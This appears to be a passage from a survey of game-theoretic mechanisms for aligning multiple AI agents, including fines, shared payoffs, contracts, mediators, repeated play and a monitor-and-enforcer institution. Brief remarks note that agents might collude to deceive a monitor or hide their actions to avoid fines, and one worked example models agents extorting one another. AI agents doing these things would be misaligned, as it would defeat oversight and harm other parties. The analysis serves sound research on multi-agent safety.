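Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this problem to writing a contract. Even a detailed contract can't cover every situation the parties would care about. In their example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room and finds a vase in its way. If the reward doesn't account for the vase, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same written instructions walks around it, because law, custom and common sense supply terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers build agents that can fill gaps from the same sources.

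Their comparison also suggests a more immediate step, which is to weaken the agent's incentive to increase whatever the designer can measure. Labour economists have found that strong rewards for measurable work draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. Suppose a pumping agent can choose a plan that earns 5 and does 4 worth of damage to the river, or a plan that earns 4 and does none. An agent that maximises earnings picks the first plan, even though it is worth only 1 after the damage is subtracted and the second is worth 4. If the agent's payoff stops rising once earnings reach 4, it has no reason to prefer the damaging plan, and a simple rule or a human reviewer can decide between the two. The designer doesn't have to put a number on the damage, but does have to guess that earnings of 4 are enough, and a cap set too low would waste real gains.

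People who sign incomplete contracts expect to renegotiate them, and a designer can likewise leave room to correct an agent's payoff when something unforeseen happens. With several principals, though, one of them could misuse this freedom. If company A can revise its agent's payoff at any time to protect the river, it can also revise it to take more water, and company B cannot easily tell in advance which it will do. The companies could agree that any revision needs both signatures or the approval of an outside body. Either arrangement would make secret changes harder, but it would also slow down correcting honest mistakes.

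## Changing the game so that the wanted outcome is an equilibrium

Two agents can serve their principals faithfully and still reach an equilibrium that both principals dislike, as they do in the reservoir game. To get a better result, a designer has to change the game by altering the payoffs, the available actions, or how often the agents interact. Such changes take effort, so it helps to know first how much worse the existing equilibrium is than the outcome the designer wants.

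### How bad an equilibrium can be

Stuart Armstrong's *Go hungry with Almost Free Lunches* describes a game in which two players each name an amount between £0 and £1,000,000, to the penny. Both receive the lower of the two amounts. If the amounts differ, the player who named the higher one also gives the other £0.02. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to name £0.

The reason is that undercutting by a penny always gains a penny. If both name £1,000,000, either player can switch to £999,999.99 and collect £1,000,000.01 with the two pence included. The other player can then go lower still, and so on down to zero. Choosing at random doesn't help. Let *y* be the highest amount player B ever names, and suppose player A sometimes names *y* or more. A would do better to name a penny less than *y* on those occasions:

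- If B names *y*, A gets a penny more than *y*, instead of *y* at most.
- If B names a penny less than *y*, A ties with B instead of paying two pence.
- If B names anything lower, A gets the same either way.

One player's highest amount is always at least as high as the other's, and that player can do better unless both name £0. Naming £0 rules out any loss, but a player who names more can lose at most two pence. Armstrong would name £1,000,000 or a penny less.

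Armstrong also shows that even when each player has only two actions, the equilibrium can be arbitrarily close to the worst possible outcome, much as in the earlier example where both agents took and got 1 each instead of 100.

Almost Free Lunches is a variant of the traveller's dilemma, which Kaushik Basu published in 1994. An airline has lost two travellers' identical suitcases and asks each traveller to claim a value. It pays both the lower claim, plus a bonus for the traveller who made it and minus an equal penalty for the other. The equilibrium is again the lowest permitted claim, but people often don't play it. Capra, Goeree and colleagues (1999) had students make repeated claims between 80 and 200 cents. When the bonus was 5 or 10 cents, average claims ended up near the top of the range. When it was 50 or 80 cents, they ended up near the bottom. The equilibrium is 80 cents in every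 case, so it predicted behaviour well only when the bonus and penalty were large.

The price of anarchy is the total welfare of the best outcome divided by that of the worst equilibrium. In the reservoir game it is 8/6, or about 1.33, and in Almost Free Lunches it is infinite because the equilibrium total is zero. The ratio only makes sense if payoffs have a meaningful zero. Adding 96 to every payoff in the reservoir game would lower the ratio to 200/198 without changing either agent's incentives.

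Travel time does have a natural zero, and for some traffic problems the price of anarchy is small. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between a wide road, which always takes one minute, and a narrow road, which takes *x*/1,000 minutes when *x* drivers use it. The narrow road never takes longer than a minute, so everyone using it is an equilibrium, with a total travel time of 1,000 minutes. The lowest possible total is 750 minutes, when half the drivers use each road. When lower totals are better, as with travel time, the price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's total divided by the lowest possible total, so here it is 1,000/750, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any road network where delays grow linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic.

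A designer whose agents share such a network might reasonably let them choose selfishly, since this would add at most a third to the minimum travel time. But that limit depends on delays rising gradually with traffic. If the narrow road took (*x*/1,000)¹⁰ minutes, selfish drivers' travel time would be about 3.5 times the minimum.

### A fine and a shared payoff in the reservoir game

Suppose a regulator charges a company a fine of *f* whenever its agent chooses Take.

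| | B: Restrain | B: Take |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 − *f* |
| **A: Take** | 5 − *f*, 0 | 3 − *f*, 3 − *f* |

If the other agent restrains, Take yields 5 − *f* and Restrain yields 4, so both choosing Restrain is an equilibrium once *f* reaches 1. Both choosing Take remains an equilibrium until *f* exceeds 3, because Take yields 3 − *f* against an agent that takes, while Restrain yields 0.

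A fine of 2 therefore leaves two equilibria. In one, both agents restrain, nobody pays the fine and each company gets 4. In the other, both agents take and each company is left with 1 after the fine, less than the 3 it would have had without the fine. A fine above 3 removes the second equilibrium, because Restrain is then better whatever the other agent does.

A designer could instead change what the agents pursue. Each agent could maximise (1 − *λ*) times its own payoff plus *λ* times the average of the two payoffs, with *λ* between 0 and 1. If both restrain, each scores 4. An agent that takes while the other restrains gets 5 but lowers the average to 2.5, so it scores 5 − 2.5*λ*. Both choosing Restrain is therefore an equilibrium when *λ* is at least 0.4.

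Both agents choosing Take remains an equilibrium for every value of *λ*, even *λ* = 1, where the agents share the same payoff.

| Shared payoff at *λ* = 1 | B: Restrain | B: Take |
|---|---|---|
| **A: Restrain** | 4 | 2.5 |
| **A: Take** | 2.5 | 3 |

If one agent switches from Take to Restrain while the other keeps taking, it loses 3 and the other gains 2, so the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5. An agent devoted entirely to the common good should therefore keep taking if it expects the other to take. Fully shared payoffs make the good outcome an equilibrium, but the bad outcome remains one too. Garrido-Merchán warns against overlooking this when treating a game with shared payoffs as a single decision problem. A planner who controls every agent can pick the best joint action, but agents that learn separately still have to arrive at the same one.

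A promise of payment can remove an unwanted equilibrium, sometimes without the payment ever being made. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two companies choose a format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free-form language, the first company gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose structured messages, these payoffs are reversed. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A platform then promises the first company a bonus of 6 if it chooses language while the second chooses structured messages. The first company would then get 4 in that case, compared with 3 for switching to structured messages, so it does best to choose language whatever the second does. The second company therefore does best to choose language too, and the platform never pays the bonus.

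The same method works in the reservoir game with a fine of only 2. Suppose the regulator promises company A a payment of 1.5 if A restrains while B takes. If B takes, A now gets 1.5 from Restrain and 1 from Take, so A restrains whatever B does. B's best response is to restrain as well, so the only equilibrium is for both to restrain. The regulator needs no outside money, since B's fine would cover the payment to A.

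A ban works like an extremely large fine, and it can raise the total payoff while leaving one party worse off. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two companies choose models to negotiate for them, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second company uses the tool, and each gets 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, both still use cheap models, but the first company gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, while the second company loses 0.05. Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that a designer could require every change to leave all parties at least as well off, which would rule out this ban unless the first company compensated the second.

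### Partial and full implementation

Economists say that a game partially implements a goal if at least one of its equilibria achieves the goal, and fully implements it if every equilibrium does. In the reservoir game, a fine between 1 and 3 or a welfare weight of at least 0.4 partially implements restraint, and a fine above 3 fully implements it.

Even well-designed payments can fall short of full implementation. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the simplest case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, honest bidding is a best response to anything the others do. But suppose one bidder values the item at 1 and bids 100, while another values it at 10 and bids 0. The first wins and pays nothing, and the second could win only by paying 100. Neither can gain by changing their bid alone, so these bids are an equilibrium, even though the item goes to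 the bidder who values it less.

Full implementation is harder when the designer doesn't know people's preferences and has to write one game that works whatever those preferences are. In work he circulated in 1977 and published in 1999, Eric Maskin identified a condition that the goal must then satisfy, called monotonicity. If the goal selects outcome *a* under one set of preferences, it must still select *a* after preferences change, provided that no outcome has risen above *a* in anyone's ranking.

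To see why, suppose a game fully implements the goal, so that some equilibrium produces *a* under the original preferences. In that equilibrium, no player can reach an outcome they prefer to *a* by changing only their own strategy. This remains true after the preferences change, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be one the goal selects, so the goal must still select *a*.

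Solomon's goal in the biblical judgement fails the monotonicity test. Two women, Anna and Beth, claim the same child, and Solomon wants to give the child to the real mother. The mother would rather see the child with the other woman than killed, while the impostor would rather see the child killed than with the mother. If Anna is the mother, Solomon wants her to have the child. If Beth is the mother instead, giving Anna the child is still Anna's favourite outcome, and it has moved up in Beth's ranking, above the child's death. Monotonicity therefore requires that Anna still get the child, but Solomon now wants Beth to have the child. No game can fully implement his goal in Nash equilibrium, although designers can sometimes get around the problem with payments.

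With at least three players, monotonicity is almost sufficient as well. Maskin needed only one further requirement, that the goal selects any outcome that all players, or all but one, rank first. These conditions matter less in the reservoir game, where the regulator knows the payoffs and can set a fine above 3.

### When a welfare weight is enough

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, apply the welfare weight *λ* to agents that share a limited resource, such as a quota of requests to an online service. Each of *n* agents chooses how much to demand. Total demand is *X*, capacity is *C*, and agent *i* receives

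*x*ᵢ − (*β*/*n*) max(0, *X* − *C*),

where *x*ᵢ is its own demand and *β*, which is greater than 1, measures how harmful overload is. The agents share the damage equally. If *β* is less than *n*, an agent that demands one more unit during an overload gains 1 and bears only *β*/*n* of the damage, so selfish agents all demand as much as they can.

With five agents and *β* = 1.6, one more unit gains the agent 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. It changes the group's total by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, or −0.12 on average. An agent with welfare weight *λ* therefore stops wanting more once 0.68(1 − *λ*) − 0.12*λ* falls to zero, which happens at *λ* = 0.85. The general threshold is

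*λ*\* = (*n* − *β*)/(*n* − 1).

If overload is more harmful, with *β* = 3, the threshold falls to 0.5. If *β* stays at 1.6 but the group grows to a hundred agents, the threshold rises to about 0.994, because each agent then bears very little of the damage it causes. This method therefore works in large groups only if the agents are almost entirely unselfish.

A high enough weight removes persistent overload because an agent that cuts its demand during an overload raises the group's total whatever the others do. In the reservoir game, no weight removes mutual taking, because an agent that holds back alone lowers the total from 6 to 5. Before relying on shared payoffs, a designer can check whether an agent that changes its behavior alone would raise the group's total.

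Even in the congestion game, the weight doesn't determine how much each agent gets. Above the threshold, any division of the full capacity is an equilibrium. If capacity is 20, five agents could each demand 4, or one could demand 12 and the others 2 each.

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the idea with five small language models from the Phi, Mistral, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Five agents shared a capacity of 20 over 20 steps, with *β* = 1.6, and they raised *λ* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Overload was frequent at low values of *λ* and fell sharply near 0.85, though more gradually for some models. When they raised *β* to 3 for one model, overload persisted until *λ* reached 0.5, then disappeared.

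These results are little evidence of how unselfish language models are, because the models only proposed possible demands, and a formula scored the proposals and selected one. The formula's private score was the demand divided by its maximum, leaving out the agent's own share of the damage. The point at which higher demand stops improving the overall score therefore depends on how the designer scales the two scores, so the match with the predicted 0.85 supports the theory less than it appears to. In less tidy settings, the agents would also need a reliable estimate of group welfare, a limitation that Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge.

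### Contracts, mediators and repeated play

Companies with no regulator above them can still change the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation as ways to do this. Talking beforehand or receiving a shared recommendation wouldn't be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player would still do better by defecting, whatever the other did.

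In a **contract**, the players agree to make payments that depend on what they do. Suppose the water companies agree that an agent that takes while the other restrains must pay the other 3.5. A lone taker then gets 1.5 instead of 5, and a lone restrainer gets 3.5 instead of 0. If the other agent restrains, an agent now gets 4 by restraining and 1.5 by taking. If the other agent takes, it gets 3.5 by restraining and 3 by taking. Restraining is better in both cases, so both agents restrain.

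The contract binds the companies only if both accept it. If both accept, each can expect 4, and if either refuses, they play the original game and each gets 3. So if one company accepts, the other does best by accepting too. If one refuses, the other's choice makes no difference, so both refusing is also an equilibrium.

A **mediator** plays on behalf of any agent that delegates to it, following a rule that everyone can read in advance. In the reservoir game, the mediator could choose Restrain for both agents if both delegate, and Take for an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can now choose Restrain, Take or Delegate, and the table lists agent A's payoffs.

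| Agent A's payoff | B: Restrain | B: Take | B: Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Restrain** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **A: Take** | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **A: Delegate** | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If both agents delegate to the mediator, each gets 4. This is an equilibrium, since an agent that withdrew would get at most 3. Delegating is never worse than choosing Take, and it is better if the other agent also delegates. It is still an equilibrium for both agents to choose Take, because an agent that delegates alone also gets 3. The mediator needs no money, but the companies have to let it control their agents' actions.

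**Repeated play** uses future losses as a punishment. Suppose that after each season the companies meet again with probability *δ*, and that each agent restrains until somebody takes, then always takes. An agent that takes first gains 1 that season and loses 1 in every later season, because it gets 3 instead of 4. The expected number of later seasons is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so restraint is an equilibrium if *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, which means *δ* ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because, once both agents are taking, neither gains by stopping. If the companies knew which season was the last, both agents would take in it, so they would have no reason to restrain in the season before, or in any earlier one.

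Always taking is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many other patterns of play. **Reputation** relies on the same kind of threat, but agents change partners and can see what a new partner did in earlier rounds.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If every player prefers some outcome of a game to one of its Nash equilibria, then each mechanism has an equilibrium that gives the players the payoffs of the preferred outcome. For repetition and reputation, this holds provided that future rounds are likely enough, and the reputation result also requires histories that include what past partners had done to others. The equilibrium is subgame-perfect, meaning that the strategies remain in equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, so it does not rely on empty threats. The theorem establishes only partial implementation, which means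 that worse equilibria can also exist. Tewolde and colleagues note that in the dilemmas they study, everyone defecting throughout remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

### Which mechanisms worked for language models

Since all four mechanisms pass the same theoretical test, Tewolde and colleagues ran experiments to see which ones help real models. They used four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma
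- a traveller's dilemma with prices from $2 to $5
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half before they share it equally
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns

The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, except under the reputation mechanism, because partners changed every round. Under the contract and mediation mechanisms, the models also proposed the terms and voted on which proposal to use.

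Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected, including in the traveller's dilemma, where people often claim high amounts. The comparison with people is loose because the bonus in this version was $2 when claims ranged over only $3, and the students in Capra and colleagues' experiment also played close to the equilibrium when the bonus was large.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column estimates what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. This calculation uses the same matches and repeatedly increases the share of the more successful models.

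| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, partly because one good proposal was usually enough. Players generally accepted the winning contract, and choosing an action afterwards was easy. Mediation did less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best action but still picked one at random, to "stay unpredictable".

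Reputation did worst, and the models didn't respond to it as the theory assumes. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, even though that makes punishment weaker. The existence of a cooperative equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that a particular group of models will find it.

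No model learned anything between rounds, so the improvement to near-perfect scores in the last column comes entirely from replacing weak models with stronger ones. A company that keeps an older agent, or an agent whose designer gave it a different objective, would slow or prevent this process.

The experimental software made every payment automatically and carried out the mediator's choices without error, an advantage that contracts and mediation might lack outside the laboratory. Repetition needs no enforcer, so it may be more useful where the parties have no court or platform that they all trust. Even perfect enforcement can do harm, since the water companies could use a contract to collude against the households as well as to commit to restraint.

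### Who imposes the fines, and what detection errors cost

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose building the enforcer into the systems that AI agents run on. They argue that training can't guarantee good behaviour once agents have goals of their own, so designers should also attach consequences to agents' visible actions. If the sanction for departing from the wanted behaviour exceeds the most any agent could gain by doing so, that behaviour becomes a Nash equilibrium, whatever the agents' goals.

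The proposal has three parts:

- A public rulebook, which Pierucci and colleagues call a manifest, lists forbidden actions and their consequences in a form that machines can read.
- A monitor, the Oracle, compares the agents' logged actions and messages with the rulebook.
- An enforcer, the Controller, moves agents between standings such as active, warned, fined and suspended.

An agent can work its way back to active standing by complying. The simplest version has only two standings, active and suspended. It is easy to understand, but it punishes a small irregularity as harshly as it punishes a cartel. It can also be too weak to deter aggressive agents, which may accept an occasional suspension and keep breaking the rules.

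Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach greatly reduces the work of auditing. To check agents directly, an auditor would have to examine every pair for harmful interactions, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. With an institution, the auditor verifies one set of rules and then monitors each agent. This comparison leaves out larger groups of agents, which might coordinate to deceive the monitor even when each agent looks compliant on its own.

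They also claim that sanctions can make compliance each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do, but their condition doesn't guarantee this. It compares the sanction only with the gain from deviating while everyone else complies. In the reservoir game that gain is 1, so a sanction of 2 meets the condition, but it is still an equilibrium for both agents to take. Compliance is dominant only if the sanction is above 3.

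Detection errors raise both figures. Suppose the monitor catches an agent that takes with probability *q*, and wrongly accuses an agent that restrains with probability *r*. The average fine is then *qf* for taking and *rf* for restraining, so only the difference between them affects the agents' choices. Both restraining is an equilibrium if

(*q* − *r*)*f* ≥ 1,

and both taking stops being one if (*q* − *r*)*f* > 3.

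| Chance of catching a taker, *q* | Chance of a false accusation, *r* | Fine that makes restraint an equilibrium | Fine that removes mutual taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | above 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.33 | above 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.33 | above 10 |

With the least accurate monitor in the table and a fine of 10, a company that always restrains pays an average of 2 per season in wrongful fines. That leaves it with 2, less than the 3 it would get if there were no fines and both agents took. If the fines are never returned to the companies, removing the bad equilibrium this way benefits them only if *q* is more than four times *r*. A designer with a poor monitor may therefore do better by improving it than by raising the fine. Very large fines also fail once they exceed what a company can pay, and they give an agent a stronger reason to hide its actions, which lowers *q*.

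Repeated play is also sensitive to errors. If agents respond to a single accusation by taking in every later season, and each season has a 5% chance of a false alarm, cooperation ends after 20 seasons on average.

Somebody must also run the monitor and collect the fines. Madmon and Tennenholtz think payments are practical on commercial platforms that already charge for computing time or access, because the platform can adjust its prices. They think payments are much less practical in open-source or decentralised systems, where often no central authority can make anyone pay. A regulator could monitor and fine water companies in the same country, but companies on opposite sides of a border might have no authority in common.

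An enforcer also has its own payoffs. If it keeps the fines, it gains from false accusations, and if the largest company pays its costs, it has a reason to overlook that company's violations. Pierucci and colleagues propose a permanent log of every sanction so that outsiders can review the enforcer's decisions. The log would help a wrongly accused company appeal, but it wouldn't reveal violations that the monitor missed or chose not to record.

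## What each agent must know about the others

A good equilibrium is of little use to the agents unless each has reason to expect the others to choose their equilibrium strategies. In the reservoir game with a fine of 2, both agents choosing Restrain is an equilibrium, but an agent that restrains alone gets nothing. The payoffs after the fine are as follows.

| | B: Restrain | B: Take |
|---|---|---|
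| **A: Restrain** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A: Take** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If agent A thinks that B will restrain with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from Restrain and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from Take. Restrain is better only when *p* is above 1/2. Each agent's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the other is to restrain.

### Why rationality is not enough

Rational players may not end up at a Nash equilibrium, even if their rationality and the payoffs are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that everyone knows these facts, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) independently showed this result, which contradicts what many people assume.

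Suppose A restrains in the fined reservoir game because it expects B to restrain. It expects this because it thinks B expects A to restrain, and so on. Meanwhile, B takes because it expects A to take, which it expects because it thinks A expects B to take, and so on. Neither agent has made a mistake in reasoning, or attributed one to the other, at any step. But A gets 0 and B gets 3, and this outcome is not an equilibrium.

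Bernheim and Pearce call a strategy rationalizable if it can be supported by an endless chain of beliefs about what the other players will do and believe, with every player at every step choosing a best response to what it expects. Common knowledge of rationality rules out only the strategies that are not rationalizable.

The gap remains when a game has only one equilibrium. This game is adapted from Bernheim and leaves out each player's fourth strategy, which is not rationalizable. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose their middle strategy.

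| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **a2** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **a3** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Player A might choose a1 because it expects B to choose b3. B would choose b3 if it expected a3, A would choose a3 if it expected b1, and B would choose b1 if it expected a1. These expectations form a loop, so all four corner strategies are rationalizable. Bernheim adds that if the players stick to the corners and are equally good at outguessing each other, each gets 3.5 on average, more than the 3 each gets in equilibrium.

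A designer can work out what common knowledge of rationality implies by repeatedly deleting strategies. The first step is to delete every strategy that does worse than some alternative, possibly a mixed one, whatever the other players do. More strategies may then be inferior in the smaller game that remains, so the designer repeats the step until there are none left to delete. Bernheim and Pearce showed that players whose rationality is common knowledge will choose strategies that survive this process, as *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* recounts.

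The more rounds of deletion a game needs, the more the agents must know about each other. In the reservoir game, a fine above 3 makes Restrain better whatever the other agent does, so one round is enough and each agent needs to know only its own payoffs. With a fine of 2 and the promise to pay A if it restrains while B takes, deletion takes two rounds. A restrains whatever it expects B to do, but B restrains only if it knows about the promise and that A is rational. With a fine of 2 and no promise, no action can be deleted, and the agents need some other reason to expect the same equilibrium.

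### What would be enough

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives the most precise account of what players must know. In the paper, a player's conjecture is its beliefs about what the others will do, and a player knows something if it assigns probability 1 to it. A player is rational if it maximises its expected payoff given its conjecture. The paper gives three sets of conditions for Nash equilibrium.

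| Situation | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Players know one another's actions | Each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose | The actions are a Nash equilibrium |
| Two players, uncertain about actions | Both players know both sets of payoffs, that both are rational, and what both conjectures are | The conjectures are a Nash equilibrium |
| Three or more players, uncertain about actions | The players have a common prior, everyone knows the payoffs and that everyone is rational, and the conjectures are common knowledge | All conjectures about any one player agree, and together they are a Nash equilibrium |

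When players' conjectures form an equilibrium, its mixed strategies describe what the players believe about one another, so no player has to choose at random. Players have a common prior if they all assign the same probabilities to the unknown facts before they receive private information. Any later disagreement then comes only from what they have learned.

To see why the two-player result holds, suppose B thinks A might restrain. B knows A's payoffs, knows that A is rational and knows what A expects, so Restrain must be a best response to A's conjecture. The same is true of every action that either player thinks possible, so each conjecture contains only best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires. In the failed case above, A expected B to restrain while B expected A to take. If A had known B's conjecture, it would have known that B would take.

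The argument fails with a third player. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails, and Rowena wins if they match while Colin wins if they differ. A third player, Matt, can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 or make a bet that pays 3 if the other two match and 0 if they don't. In equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads half the time, independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt should refuse it. But if Matt thinks they will match with probability 3/4, the bet is worth 2.25 to him, and he takes it. Everyone agrees that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to show heads or tails, and everyone expects Matt to bet, yet these expectations do not form an equilibrium.

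If the players have no common prior, this can happen even when all their conjectures are common knowledge. With a common prior, it can still happen when everyone knows the conjectures, knows that everyone knows them, and so on for any finite number of steps. An AI agent might easily hold a belief like Matt's about two other agents that run on the same underlying model.

The first set of conditions is the least demanding for agents from different developers, because an agent that can reliably tell what the others will do doesn't need to know their goals. It would be enough for each company to publish a pumping schedule that it cannot alter. The agents also don't need to know that the result is an equilibrium.

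The conditions for two uncertain players are much stricter. Each developer would have to disclose, credibly to the other, what its agent maximises. Both would also have to be sure that both agents reliably choose best responses, which GPT-4o failed to do in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments.

A player can know what another player expects even in ordinary situations. In Aumann and Brandenburger's example, a car buyer may know what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and therefore know what he expects of her. Two developers could likewise know each other's expectations if both predicted each other's agents from the same public test results. With three or more developers, the results and the method of prediction would need to be common knowledge. An announcement that everyone watches together might achieve this, but a series of private briefings would not.

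Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. As they point out, players can reach an equilibrium by accident without knowing much of anything, and agents that adjust to one another during training might do the same.

### Private information and common priors

Agents usually know things about themselves that others don't, such as how badly their company needs water. Game theorists model this by giving each player several possible types, a method that John Harsanyi introduced in the late 1960s. A type specifies everything the player knows privately. Each player knows its own type and uses a common prior to assign probabilities to the others' types.

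In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response on average over the types the others might have. In symbols, if *P* is the common prior and *s*ⱼ(*t*ⱼ) is what player *j* does when its type is *t*ⱼ, then player *i*'s choice when its type is *t*ᵢ must maximise

Σ *P*(*t*₋ᵢ | *t*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ), *s*₋ᵢ(*t*₋ᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all combinations of the other players' types and *u*ᵢ may also depend on the types.

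Suppose that, in the fined reservoir game, company B might have a supply contract that forces its agent to take. B knows whether it has this contract, but A doesn't. Both agents start from a probability of 0.3 that the contract exists. If B restrains whenever it has no contract, A expects 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from Restrain and 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4 from Take. There is then an equilibrium in which A restrains and B restrains unless the contract prevents it.

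Now suppose that A's probability is 0.6, while B still assumes that it is 0.3. A expects 1.6 from Restrain and 1.8 from Take, so it chooses Take. An unconstrained B expects A to restrain, so it chooses Restrain and gets 0, even though both agents calculated correctly from their own assumptions.

Threats make such disagreements more dangerous. Suppose one agent demands a payment and threatens to damage the other if it refuses. The target loses 3 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. It doesn't know whether the threatener can bind itself to carry out the threat or is bluffing. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability *p*, it loses 10*p* on average by refusing, so it gives in only if *p* is above 0.3. A threatener that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to give in, because carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for both.

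| Threatener's probability | Target's probability | What a threatener that can bind itself does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Expects a refusal and doesn't bind itself | Nobody executes a threat |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Expects the target to give in and binds itself | The target gives in and loses 3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | Expects the target to give in and binds itself | The target refuses and loses 10 |

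In the last row, the threatener assumes that the target shares its figure of 0.4. With that figure, the target would expect to lose 4 by refusing, more than the 3 it would lose by giving in. But the target's own figure is 0.2, so it expects to lose only 2 by refusing. It refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

The danger arises only when the threatener's figure is above 0.3 and the target's is below it. If the figures were 0.7 and 0.5, the agents would disagree just as much, but the target would still give in. A common prior prevents threats from being carried out in this example, but it doesn't prevent extortion, because the target still gives in when both agents' figure is 0.4.

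Separately built agents have no particular reason to start from the same prior. An agent's beliefs may be a complicated property of a neural network, and agents can rarely check their guesses about one another's private information. Averaging the probabilities that agents report wouldn't work, because the target of a threat gains by claiming to think the threat is a bluff.

Principals could instead coordinate fully on how their agents learn, so that both always form the same probabilities from public information. A less ambitious proposal is to agree in advance on how the agents will choose a shared probability in high-stakes encounters. The principals would pick a standard that measures how well a probability fits the data both agents can see, and the agents would use the one that fits best. If the shared record contained 20 refused threats, 4 of which were carried out, a standard based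 on squared errors would give 4/20, or 0.2. Both agents would use that figure, and the threatener would have no reason to bind itself.

Principals who can agree on all this could perhaps avoid the problem by building a single agent, which is a fair objection to full coordination. The objection is weaker against a narrow procedure, since companies that would never merge their systems may still agree on how to read a public record. That record could mislead them, though, because it only includes threats that were carried out. Threats that made the target give in are missing, and those may have been the most credible. The agents would also have to recognise which encounters call for the procedure.

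### Learning by observation

Agents that meet repeatedly might not need to know much at the start, because they can learn from what the others do. Bernheim, however, doubted that repetition explains equilibrium. He argued that if players know they will meet again, the whole series of rounds is a new game, and a stable pattern of play across rounds need not be an equilibrium of that game.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees what everyone does, and always chooses what is best given its beliefs about the others' strategies for the whole repeated game. It updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that best predicted what happened. The paper proves that if the initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use,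 the players eventually predict one another accurately and play something very close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

In an earlier version for two players, Kalai and Lehrer state the condition more simply. Each player's beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent has chosen.

Suppose both water agents restrain at first, and A assigns probability 0.5 to B never taking first, 0.3 to B taking from the first season, and 0.2 to B taking from the tenth. When B restrains in the first season, A rules out the second possibility and raises the other two to about 0.71 and 0.29. If B also restrains in the tenth, A becomes certain that B will never take first. But if A had assigned the true strategy probability 0, no evidence could have raised it.

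The condition is hard to meet because each player's best response to its beliefs must be a strategy that the others consider possible. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will defect from then on. The best response to any such belief is another strategy of the same kind, so the condition holds. The players then converge to an equilibrium. They may cooperate forever, but they may also end up both defecting forever, which neither wanted.

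The condition fails if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Tit-for-tat cooperates again once the opponent does, so a player that has defected may do best to cooperate again to restore cooperation. No strategy in the original set does that, so the best response is now outside the set, and an opponent who considers only that set assigns it zero probability.

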